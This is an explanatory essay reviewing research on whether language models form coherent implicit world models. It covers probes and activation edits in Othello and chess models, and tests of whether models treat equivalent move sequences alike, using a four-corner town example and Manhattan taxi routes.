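# Do scale and reinforcement learning make language models' implicit world models more coherent?

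## What an implicit world model is and what it means for one to be coherent

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Predicting well often depends on facts the text doesn't state outright, such as where the pieces stand after twenty moves of a chess game, or which street corner a list of directions has reached. An implicit world model is the representation of a situation and its rules that a language model forms in training without being explicitly given one. Coherence is the degree to which a model's representations and answers fit a single possible world. Researchers have found signs of implicit world models in many networks, and these are often partly right and partly self-contradictory. They disagree about whether bigger models and more reinforcement learning (training by reward) will remove the contradictions. Some of that disagreement is about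 evidence, and a fair amount comes from people using "coherent" to mean different things.

In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tests actions on it before taking them, as Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. Engineers have since built such models on purpose. *World Models* (2018), for instance, describes an agent in which a large network first learns to predict a simulated environment, and a small controller then learns to act with its help. The designers of such an agent know which part is the world model, but no part of a language model is designed to be one, so researchers have to look for one.

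### How a language model works and how developers train it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, or moves if the model is trained on game transcripts. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that might come next, which is called next-token prediction. The computation uses parameters, numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards; a large model has billions of them. It also produces activations, the intermediate numbers that the network's layers compute for a particular text. If a model has learned a city's street plan, the plan must be stored in the parameters, while the corner that the current route has reached can be represented only in the activations.

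The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes several stages of training. In pretraining, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems without example answers to copy, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the kind of output that passed more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before it answers. Unlike training, writing out this reasoning leaves the parameters unchanged, but each line becomes input for the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains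 in capability have come increasingly from the later training stages and from computation at the time of use, and less from size alone.

### States, and a town with four corners

An invented town has a bakery in its southwest corner, a chapel in the northwest, a school in the southeast and a depot in the northeast. Four two-way streets join them in a square. A small language model trains on routes through this town, without a map. Each route is a line of text with a start, a destination, some turns and the word "stop", for example "bakery, depot, north, east, stop". Going north and then east from the bakery leads to the depot, and so does going east and then north.

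The state is everything about a situation that matters for what can happen next. In the town, it consists of the current corner and the destination, because the corner determines which turns are legal and the destination determines whether "stop" is legal. There are sixteen states. The state does not include the route the walker took to the corner, which matters for much of what follows.

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that even the term "world model" has no precise definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer one, and their example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room. A camera turns the room into images, and the network turns the images into motor commands. The candidate world model is the robot's position on a simple floor plan. There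 are two ways to get from the room to a position on the plan. A person can look at the room and mark the spot, or one can feed the camera image through the first part of the network and read the spot off the activations. If both ways give the same answer, the activations contain the world model. In symbols, with *w* for the world, α for the camera, f₁ for the first part of the network, g for the reading step and φ for the person's marking:

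φ(*w*) = g(f₁(α(*w*)))

Both φ and g have to be simple functions. Otherwise g could do all the computation itself, and we would learn nothing about the network from the equation. g is often a linear function, which is a weighted sum of the activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read activations in this way.

Li and colleagues add conditions that rule out trivial successes. They count a world model as learned only if an equally simple function could not have read it from the input, and as emergent only if such a function could not read it from the output. The four-corner town meets neither condition. The starting corner, the number of norths minus souths, and the number of easts minus wests determine the current corner, so a simple function can read it from the input. Each corner also has its own pair of legal turns, so a simple function can read the corner from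 the predictions. The town works as an illustration, but an experiment would need a larger one.

A world model is causal if some aspect of the output depends on it, and local if it works for only some inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that no one will find more than a local model in a general-purpose system. Good performance is not part of the definition. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see little use in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

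Their definition covers the situation and leaves the effects of actions to later work. It therefore captures only part of an implicit world model, which also includes the rules for getting from one state to another. It does imply a limited form of coherence, though. If the equation held exactly, "north, east" and "east, north" would give the same reading, because the walker stands at the depot both times. Real networks satisfy such equations only approximately, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and a network may rely partly on a world model and partly on rules of thumb, so it can still be incoherent.

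### Coherence is not accuracy, completeness or success

Suppose a model never allows a turn west from the depot, where "allows" means "gives more than a negligible probability". This is a mistake, since the street to the chapel runs both ways. But if the model does not allow the turn after any route to the depot, and its other predictions agree, it has a coherent map of a slightly different town, one where that street is one-way. Now suppose a second model does not allow the turn after "north, east" but allows it after "east, north". Both routes lead to the depot, so no map of a town fits both predictions. The second model is less coherent than the first, even though it makes fewer wrong predictions.

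The same distinction turns up in research on models that predict physical motion. *Operator-Mismatch Contrastive Learning for World-Relative Trajectory Coherence* (2026) sorts possible futures into those valid in the present world, those valid only under different laws, and those valid nowhere. A method that scores futures only on how plausible they look can miss the difference between the first two. A model of this world needs to be accurate as well as coherent. Coherence is still valuable in itself, because correcting the single error about the one-way street would fix every route that depends on it, whereas no single correction would fix a patchwork of exceptions.

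Completeness is different again. A model that had only ever met the street between the bakery and the chapel could represent it faultlessly and have nothing at all for the eastern half of town. Nor does a large stock of facts guarantee the structure that connects them. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tests separately whether a model can recover descriptions of places it met in training and whether it can predict descriptions for regions it never saw, on the grounds that success at the former does not establish the latter. (When Li and colleagues call a world model "causally complete", they mean something unrelated, namely that it fully determines the network's output.)

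The most harmful mistake is to confuse coherence with success at a task. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. When the clues allowed only one arrangement, GPT-4, then a leading model, answered correctly every time. The researchers then took pairs of different clue lists that allowed the same arrangements, and checked whether the model accepted the same further clues after both. GPT-4 scored 0.21 on this test, where a perfect model scores 1. The models are old and the puzzles tiny, so we can't infer from these results how current systems would perform. But they do show that a model can solve a problem without consistently tracking which arrangements the clues allow.

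### Five things the question can mean

The town model might be called coherent if the corner can be read from its activations. Researchers can test this by training a probe on the activations from some routes and checking whether it identifies the right corner on others. The best-known early results of this kind came from models of the board game Othello. For ordinary language, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, fed a 3-billion-parameter Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found that linear probes recovered the spatial relation almost perfectly. They also tested whether the relations combine as directions in space do, so that "above" plus "right" gives the diagonal between them. The sum lay about 7 degrees from the true diagonal after they reduced the activations to a few dimensions, but about 67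 degrees from it in the full activation space, so the relations fit together this way only in a small part of the model's activations.

A coherent model should also treat different routes to the same state alike. With the same destination, it should allow the same continuations after "north, east" as after "east, north". Vafa and colleagues call their test of this sequence compression. They pair it with sequence distinction, which tests whether a model correctly distinguishes the continuations allowed after two histories that lead to different states. An incoherent model can easily pass either test alone. For example, a model that gave every turn the same probability everywhere would pass the compression test because it would treat the two routes to the depot identically, but it would fail the distinction test because it would treat the route to the school the same way too. Both tests use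 the model's predictions rather than its activations, so a model may fail them even if a probe of its activations always identifies the right corner.

Tehenan and colleagues stress that a probe shows what information is available in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. To test for use, researchers edit the activations and see whether the output changes, which is called a causal intervention. If the walker is at the chapel, bound for the depot, the model might predict "east". When researchers change the encoded corner to the school, the prediction should switch to "north". Even a model that passes this test may use the information unreliably, predicting correctly on short walks but making errors after eighty turns around the square. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports something like this for a model of Manhattan taxi routes, whose errors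 had led many readers, including Quanta Magazine, to conclude that it had no coherent map. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in general language models, which encoded new meanings given in a prompt but struggled to apply them. The best closed reasoning models were also unreliable on the task, though the researchers could examine only their answers.

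We can also test whether the structure carries over to a new task. Suppose we teach the town model, from a handful of examples, which routes end under a street lamp. It learns that "north, east" does and "north" does not. If it extrapolates by corner, it will also predict a lamp for "east, north", which leads to the same corner. If it extrapolates from the last word, it will predict a lamp for every route that ends in "east", but not for "east, north". In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general method, the inductive bias probe, which tests what structure a model assumes when it extrapolates from a few examples. Despite its name, the method does not read activations. They treat a world model as a mapping from inputs to states, and build small new tasks in which the answer depends only on the state. They favor this method partly because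 ordinary probes may find several representations in the same activations and cannot determine which of them the model relies on.

Finally, a model's separate answers should fit one world. If a model says that the depot is north of the school but, in a fresh conversation, denies that the school is south of the depot, one of its answers must be wrong. Probabilities have to agree as well. If the school and the depot are the only places on the east side of town, a model that gives a 30% probability to the walker being at each should give 60%, not 70%, to the walker being on the east side. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) applies a similar check to systems that sort text into broad and narrow categories, and compares the size of the disagreement with the systems' accuracy. Such checks require only answers, so they are well suited to closed commercial models. However, they reveal little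 about the source of the consistency, which could be a map, a store of memorized facts or written reasoning.

### Why "more coherent" needs a measure and a lever

These questions can have different answers for the same model, and a change that improves one answer may not affect another. In the seating puzzles, the score for telling different states apart (sequence distinction) rose from 0.23 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to 0.57 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The score for treating equivalent clue lists alike (sequence compression) went from 0.18 to 0.25, a difference within the range of chance given the standard errors that Vafa and colleagues report. The larger model's picture of the seats was therefore clearly more coherent by the first measure, but there is little evidence that it was more coherent by the second.

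*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines long-horizon coherence differently, as whether a chain of predictions stays usable as it grows longer. This depends on both the quality of the world model and how small errors accumulate. *From Word to World* (2025) measured a version of this in language models fine-tuned to simulate text environments. In three well-structured settings, 91% to 96% of the action sequences that worked in the simulation also worked in the real environment. For a shopping website with open-ended search results, the figure was typically below 80%. Models of about 1.5 billion parameters were enough to predict the next state in the structured settings, but larger models did markedly better in the more complex ones.

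Anyone who claims an improvement also has to specify what was changed. The main candidates are model size, training data, the training objective, reinforcement learning, and reasoning at answer time. Comparisons between commercial models rarely isolate one of these factors, because a new release tends to differ from the last in several at once. Researchers can isolate them by training small models themselves. In the taxi-route case, for example, Beckmann and colleagues judged that the choice of training data mattered more than size or objective.

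The effect of reasoning at answer time is the easiest to misinterpret. If the town model writes down the current corner after every turn ("now at the chapel, now at the depot"), its answers may become perfectly consistent, because it can base each new prediction on the last line it wrote. But its parameters are unchanged, and the old contradictions may well return if it has to answer without writing.

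## Reading board positions from a model's activations

The most direct way to look for a world model is to try to read the state from the activations with a probe. Board games suit this work because a short program can compute the true position after any list of moves, so researchers can check each reading. The early paper *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) used prompts instead of probes. Its models were trained on a notation that gives each move as a starting square followed by a destination, so the researchers could supply a game plus a starting square and check whether the model predicted a destination that the piece on that square could reach. Each prompt tests only one piece, while a probe can recover the whole board.

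### Training a probe and judging its score

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the game of Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a line between itself and another disc of the same color, and the trapped discs flip to that color. A list of moves records where each disc was placed but not its current color, because a disc can flip many times in a game.

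The team trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four center squares start full). The team trained one version on 80% of a set of about 140,000 championship games, holding back the rest, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this accuracy, because a model trained without any of the games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games that weren't in its training data.

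To test whether the model tracked the board, the researchers ran it on an unfinished game and saved the 512 activations that one of its layers produced at the latest move. An ordinary program replayed the same moves and recorded whether each square was black, white or empty. The researchers trained a probe on many such pairs of activations and labels. The probe consists of 64 small classifiers, one per square. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations for each of the three possible answers and picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear classifier has an extra layer of computation between the activations and the sums. Training changes the classifiers' weights but not the language model's. The researchers then scored the probe on a fifth of the examples, which they had kept out of training, and repeated the procedure for every layer.

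A probe's error rate needs to be compared with a baseline. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong only 47% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained probes on an untrained copy of the network with random parameters. Nonlinear probes had an error of about 26% on this copy, because its activations still contain some information about the input moves. On the model trained on random games, their error fell to 1.7% at the best layer, and on the model trained on championship games it fell to 9.4%. Linear probes did much worse, with errors above 20% at every layer of both models.

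A large probe may also simply fit whatever labels it receives. Researchers can check this by shuffling the labels, so that each set of activations is paired with another example's answer, and retraining the probe. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) did this 999 times per comparison for probes of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The scores averaged 0.50, which is chance level, and none exceeded 0.61, so these probes could not have reached a high score through flexibility alone.

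### Changing the board inside the model

To find out whether the model uses the board that the probe reads, Li and colleagues carried out a causal intervention. Suppose there is a white disc on E6, and we want the model to treat it as black. The probe gives some reading of the present activations, and calculus shows in which direction to nudge each activation so that the reading moves toward the desired board. With *x* for the activations, p for the probe, B′ for the desired board, L for the probe's error and α for the size of the step, each nudge is

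x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

The edit left the list of moves and the model's parameters unchanged. The team repeated it at every layer from the middle of the network to the end, because later layers also use unedited activations and partly restored the old disc.

To score an edit, the researchers counted the legal moves on the new board, took that many of the model's top predictions, and added up the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Measured against the new board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. In a second set of 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because the model can't have learned what to play on those boards from games that reached them.

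### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes left doubt about whether the model represented the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a skeptic can say a model doesn't really represent a board that only a complicated function can extract. After all, we can find jet streams in a climate model without supposing that the model understands them.

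In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of this doubt by labeling each disc in the same trained network's games "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. With these labels, a linear probe read 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer. With the black and white labels, linear probes had read only 75% correctly and nonlinear probes 98.7%. Guessing each square's most common content at that point in the game gives 61.8%.

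Black moves on odd turns and White on even ones, so "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. To convert "mine" to "black", a probe has to swap the labels every other turn, which a weighted sum can't do. The board had been linearly readable all along, and Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions", because a probe may fail only because the researcher picked the wrong labels.

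Linear directions also make it much easier to edit the model's representation of the board. Adding the probe's "mine" direction for a square to the activations at each layer changed that square's disc from "yours" to "mine". This left 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without an edit, and worked as well as the more elaborate method. Erasing a disc left only 0.02 errors.

They also found that the board does not fully explain the network's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in a game, few squares are empty and many of them are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut for finding them. But edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, averaging 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the network apparently uses both.

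### Chess, and a model twice the size

These results came from random games, and the same techniques had worked poorly on the Othello model trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human data set was too small. He trained two models of the same width, one with 8 layers and one with 16, on 16 million human chess games, which they read one character at a time. He trained linear probes to classify each square as one of 13 options: empty, or one of six kinds of piece on either side.

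For the causal test, he picked a piece the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. He then checked whether the model's next moves were legal on a board without that piece. An unedited model does badly on this test because it usually tries to move the missing piece.

| | 8 layers, 25 million parameters | 16 layers, 50 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Squares read correctly, trained network | 99.1% | 99.6% |
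| Squares read correctly, untrained network | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Legal moves on the board without the piece, no edit | 41.0% | 40.5% |
| Legal moves on the board without the piece, after the edit | 90.4% | 92.0% |

The probe's error rate fell by more than half in the larger model, from 0.9% of squares to 0.4%, or from about 0.58 wrong squares per board to 0.26. The gain from editing was only slightly larger. This is some evidence that size helps, but it comes from a single pair of small models that differ only in depth. The edits also had side effects. After Karvonen deleted one pawn, the probe's readings of the other pawns became less distinct.

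The chess models represented the players' skill as well as the board. Skill is part of the state when the task is to predict human moves, because strong and weak players often make different moves in the same position. A probe could tell low-rated players from high-rated ones about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for an untrained network. Adding a direction for high skill to the larger model's activations raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that started with 20 random moves. The model seems to have been predicting a bad player's moves because the random opening looked like bad play.

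### Larger models

Later work covers a much wider range of sizes, though not always with probes. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, from the smallest GPT-2 up to models with 7 billion parameters. Larger versions of the same model made fewer illegal predictions. Comparisons between different kinds of model are harder to interpret. After training on 20,000 random games, the three 7-billion-parameter models erred on 34% to 38% of moves and the smallest GPT-2 on 27%, but for at least two of the large models, the team trained only a small add-on and kept the other parameters fixed. The amount of data mattered far more. With the full set of over 20 million games, every model's error was below 0.1%.

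Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, partly because a probe can pick up accidental correlations and partly because it doesn't show how the squares are arranged relative to one another. They instead learned a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how well the two then lined up. Similarity ranged from 69% to 97%, which they consider stronger evidence of a board model than the earlier probes provided. That is doubtful, because the models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games and still predicted illegal moves more than a quarter of the time in the random games. The models can't all have shared an accurate board, and may have shared little more than a record of the moves so far.

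*A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) reports that linear probes could also read features of chess positions from off-the-shelf, general-purpose Qwen and Mistral models, without any extra training of the models. The probes did clearly worse on Mistral than on Qwen, but still much better than chance. Other researchers have applied the method to places on a map and to Rubik's cube positions. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million games, instead trains networks to output the exact board. It can therefore show whether a given design is able to track the state, but not whether a network would learn to do so just by predicting moves.

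### One board or a bag of heuristics?

Even when probes can read the board from a model's activations, the model may have computed it with many narrow rules. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), a post co-written by Karvonen on the forum LessWrong, found many such rules in Othello-GPT. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved at A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the readings of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". The rule does not cover the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Because it ignores whose discs are on B4 and C4, it is also sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the reading.

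The model seemed to predict legal moves in a similar way. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs make some move legal. For about three quarters of these patterns, the researchers found a neuron in one of three later layers that detected, almost without error, a group of patterns including that one. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves had been played. The researchers could not rule out that the model also uses a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it doesn't.

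This matters for coherence because a large collection of local rules can be right in one corner of the board and wrong in another, or fail only on a rare combination of discs.

Some readers replied in the comments that Othello-GPT may have no better way to compute the board. A person following a game updates one board after each move, which takes up to 60 sequential steps. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and when it computes the board at one move, it can't use the finished board from the previous move, because that board exists only in a layer too late to be of use. It has to work from partial results that are probably right. One commenter added that even a textbook program for checking legal moves would look like many unrelated local checks if they all ran at the same time. Finding what look like unrelated checks inside a network therefore doesn't tell us whether its overall computation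 is systematic.

The causal edits answer the objection better, but only in part. Changing the representation of one disc produced the right legal moves for the new board, even for boards that no game can reach. This should not have happened if the network's rules led directly from past moves to next moves, so the local rules must write to and read from a common representation of the board. However, the edits can't show that the rules are uniform, because neurons that detect patterns of discs would respond to an edited board just as a general algorithm would. Othello-GPT most plausibly has a single representation of the board, maintained by a great many local rules.

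*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) adds support for the shared board. The researchers trained networks the same size as Othello-GPT on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the outermost trapped discs, and in another, the trapped discs vanish. Editing the network's internal board in one game worked nearly as well with the other game's probe as with the matching probe. The researchers also paired ordinary Othello with a copy whose tokens they had scrambled, so that the same token stood for different squares in the two games. The network learned the same arrangement of the board for both vocabularies, but in a rotated form. The similarity between the two games' probe directions was 0.03, where 1 would be identical, and rose to 0.98 after a rotation of the activation space. Random directions treated the same way reached 0.68.

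A long list of moves is very rarely legal in both ordinary Othello and the version with vanishing discs. When Chawla and colleagues gave the network long lists that were legal in both, probes read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the vanishing-disc board with about 67%. The network had in effect settled on the ordinary board instead of keeping track of both.

### Illegal moves from a correct board

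Chess also provides some evidence against coherent world models. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models with 86 million parameters each and then tried to trick them into illegal moves. Their most effective opponent always chose the legal move that gave the model's most likely illegal reply the highest probability. On ordinary test games, models trained on the larger data sets predicted legal moves more than 99.7% of the time. Against this opponent, the four models trained on 10 million random games each made an illegal move in at least 97% of games. One model trained on 16 million human games did so in about 39% of games, or 86% when play began after 60 random moves.

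Faulty internal boards were mostly not to blame for the illegal moves. A different opponent chose its moves to make the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible, and it sometimes caused fewer illegal moves than an opponent that played the model's own top-ranked moves. When a model trained on one of the three largest data sets made an illegal move against the opponent that targeted the probe, the move was also illegal on the board the probe read from the model's activations in more than 80% of cases. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has no causal role in most of their models.

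These results don't necessarily contradict Karvonen's, because Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, while he made his edits mostly in the middle of the network. The choice of layer seems to matter a lot. When he edited just one layer of the smaller model, 85.5% of moves were legal with the best middle layer and 42.5% with the last layer, compared with 41.0% without an edit. By the last layer, the network has presumably already computed its move and no longer uses what remains of the board. So the new results don't show that chess models choose moves without using their board representations. The illegal moves are still a failure, though, because the activations usually contained the information that would have prevented them.

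### What a high probe score leaves open

If a probe does far better on a trained network than on an untrained one, training has taught the network to compute the board state and represent it in a form the probe can read. If edits along the probe's directions also change the network's predictions to fit the edited board, the network uses that state, at least at the edited layers. Neither result establishes that the represented board is coherent.

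One reason is that the 64 classifiers work separately. If their errors were independent, 99.6% accuracy per square would mean that about 77% of boards were entirely correct, and 99.1% would mean about 56%. The score also counts all wrong squares equally, even though a reading that puts a bishop one square off usually still describes a possible chess position and a reading with two white kings does not. Vafa and colleagues' compression test compares different move orders that lead to the same position, which this score does not do.

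## Testing whether a model recognises the same state reached by different routes

The sequence compression and sequence distinction tests need only a model's predictions, unlike probes, which use its activations. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to taxi routes, Othello and logic puzzles, and concluded that a model can do very well at a task even when its world model is incoherent.

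### The world as a finite automaton

The method works for any world that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a finite alphabet of tokens. A transition function gives exactly one next state for each combination of state and token. Some states are accepting, and a sequence that ends in one is valid. Vafa and colleagues simplify this by using a single reject state. Any illegal token leads to it, no token leads out of it, and every other state is accepting.

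The four-corner town fits this description. It needs one state for each of the sixteen combinations of corner and destination, and one more for a finished route. Turning west from the bakery leads to the reject state because no street runs that way.

W(q) is the set of all valid continuations from state q, and M(s) is the set of continuations that the model allows after history s. A trained model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a continuation counts as allowed if each token in it gets a probability above a threshold ε, usually 0.01. The model has recovered the automaton if M(s) = W(q) for every state q and every history s that leads to q.

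Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the automaton if and only if it allows exactly the legal next tokens after every history. A continuation is valid exactly when each of its tokens is legal at that point, so a model that is right about every next token is right about every continuation. The proof covers only perfect prediction, so it does not justify the common practice of counting how often a model's top prediction is legal. A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly and still be far from recovering the automaton.

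### A guesser that is legal 99% of the time

Their example is a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a vertical grid with seven columns until the grid is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column. A move is illegal only if the column is full.

Now take a "model" that always gives each column a probability of 1/7. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, which makes 1,001 possibilities, and only one of them is a full column. The share of states with no full column is

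(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

In more than 99% of states, then, whatever this model picks is legal, although it contains no information about the board.

The test is weak because different states often have the same legal next moves. In the town, a walker at the bakery can go north or east whether the destination is the depot or the chapel. The difference only appears later, when "north, stop" is valid for a walker bound for the chapel but not for one bound for the depot.

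### Boundaries between states

Two histories are equivalent if every continuation is valid after both or invalid after both. The mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed in the late 1950s that a finite automaton can describe a set of sequences exactly when the histories fall into finitely many groups of equivalents, and that the smallest such automaton has one state for each group. This result, the Myhill-Nerode theorem, implies that for any two states of the smallest automaton, some continuation is valid from one but not the other.

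The continuation that distinguishes two states may be long. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two Connect-4 boards with the same legal next moves. The shortest sequence that is valid on only one of the boards is four moves long, and some of the sequences that distinguish them are 30 moves long. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are valid on both boards and so do not distinguish them.

The Myhill-Nerode boundary from state q₁ to state q₂ is the set of shortest continuations that separate them. Each one is valid from q₁ and invalid from q₂, but becomes valid from both if we remove its last token. Let q₁ be the bakery with the depot as the destination, and q₂ the bakery with the chapel as the destination. Among continuations of up to three tokens, the boundary contains "north, east, stop" and "east, north, stop". (Longer ones exist too, because the walker can go back and forth before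 arriving.)

A model implies a boundary of its own. Take a history s₁ that leads to q₁ and a history s₂ that leads to q₂, and find the shortest continuations that the model allows after s₁ but not after s₂. With B_W for the true boundary and B_M for the model's, the two basic measures are

recall = |B_W ∩ (M(s₁) ∖ M(s₂))| / |B_W|

precision = |B_M ∩ (W(q₁) ∖ W(q₂))| / |B_M|

The vertical bars denote the size of a set, ∩ means "in both sets", and ∖ means "in the left set but not the right". Recall is the share of the true differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. Suppose the town model gets "north, east, stop" right for both destinations but never allows "east, north, stop". It also allows "north, stop" for the walker going to the depot but not for the one going to the chapel, when the reverse is correct. If we consider only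 continuations of up to three tokens and the model is otherwise correct, it reproduces one of the two true differences, and one of its own two differences is real, so recall and precision are both 1/2.

To compute the distinction scores, Vafa and colleagues draw random pairs of different states and average recall and precision over the pairs. The Connect-4 guesser has a recall of 0 because it allows the same continuations after every history.

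For the compression score, the researchers draw two different histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary between them is empty, so recall is undefined and any distinction the model draws between them is a mistake. Precision is 0 if the researchers find any such mistake and, by convention, 1 if they find none. The compression score is the share of pairs with no mistake found, and the guesser would score 1.

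The researchers cannot check every continuation, so they sample 30 complete ones from the model after the first of two taxi routes. They then check whether every token in these continuations also clears the threshold after the second route. The pair fails if any token falls below it. More sampling could only uncover more failures, so the reported score is an upper limit.

It is also a harsh standard. If each continuation failed independently with a probability of just 2.3%, half of all pairs would fail.

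### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The main experiment uses a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each leading in one of eight compass directions. A state is an intersection plus a destination, so there are about 21 million states. The model trains on sequences with the same form as the routes through the four-corner town and never gets the map.

Vafa and colleagues made three training sets. For the first, they computed the shortest path between the pickup and dropoff points of each of a set of real taxi rides from early 2014. For the second, they did the same after randomly lengthening the streets in 50 different ways to imitate traffic. The third consists of random walks, in which every turn is a random choice among the legal ones. On each set they trained two models from scratch, one with 89.3 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion, and analyzed whichever predicted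 held-out routes better.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Parameters of the chosen model | 89.3 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Top prediction is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
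| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

All three models do very well by the usual standards but score poorly on compression. The share of their top predictions that were legal rounds to 100%, and a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from the last layer, compared with 10% of the time for an untrained network. Between new pairs of points, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-path model were the shortest. On compression, even the random-walk model, which separates different states almost perfectly, failed on half of the pairs of routes that led to the same state.

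The other two models scored low partly because of their training data. The researchers reached each test state by random walks, which are very different from shortest paths, so these models had to continue from unfamiliar kinds of histories. Training also did little to raise the probability of a legal turn in the wrong direction above 1%, since no training route would take it. Balogh and Jelasity make the same point about chess, where a model that learns only to predict good games cannot distinguish illegal moves from merely bad ones. So a model could in principle have an accurate map and still score badly on distinction recall.

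Gaps in the training routes don't explain the random-walk model's failures, because those routes contained every kind of legal turn. Its compression score was 100% when the researchers compared only the next turn after two equivalent routes, but 50% when they compared full continuations, so the disagreements arise later in the continuations. The model may represent the two routes' shared endpoint correctly and then make errors after it, which is how Beckmann and colleagues later explained the failures.

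### How much depends on the threshold

A stricter threshold makes the model allow less, and a looser one makes it allow more. For the random-walk model, the researchers got these scores from smaller samples:

| Threshold ε | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

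Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold. This is true in that no threshold gives perfect scores, but the degree of incoherence varies widely. At a threshold of 0.0001, the model passes the compression test for about four in five pairs and still separates different states almost perfectly. At 0.01, it passes the compression test for fewer than half. Neither threshold is obviously right, and Balogh and Jelasity criticize the method for needing such an ad hoc choice. The shortest-path model does badly at every threshold, since its distinction recall never exceeds 0.29.

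The scores also changed between versions of the study. In the June 2024 preprint, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit* (2024), the compression scores were 0.19 for shortest paths, 0.07 for noisy shortest paths and 0.68 for random walks. The ranking is the same in the final version, and random walks score much higher than the others in both. I would be wary of reading much into the exact values.

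### The reconstructed map

To show what the incoherence looks like, Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that each model's routes imply. They kept the true intersections and collected 6,400 routes between random pairs of points. Their algorithm drew the real streets each route followed. When a route contained an impossible turn, the algorithm added a false street, choosing the endpoint that allowed the most later turns. It could not draw a street longer than a set distance or give one intersection two streets in the same direction.

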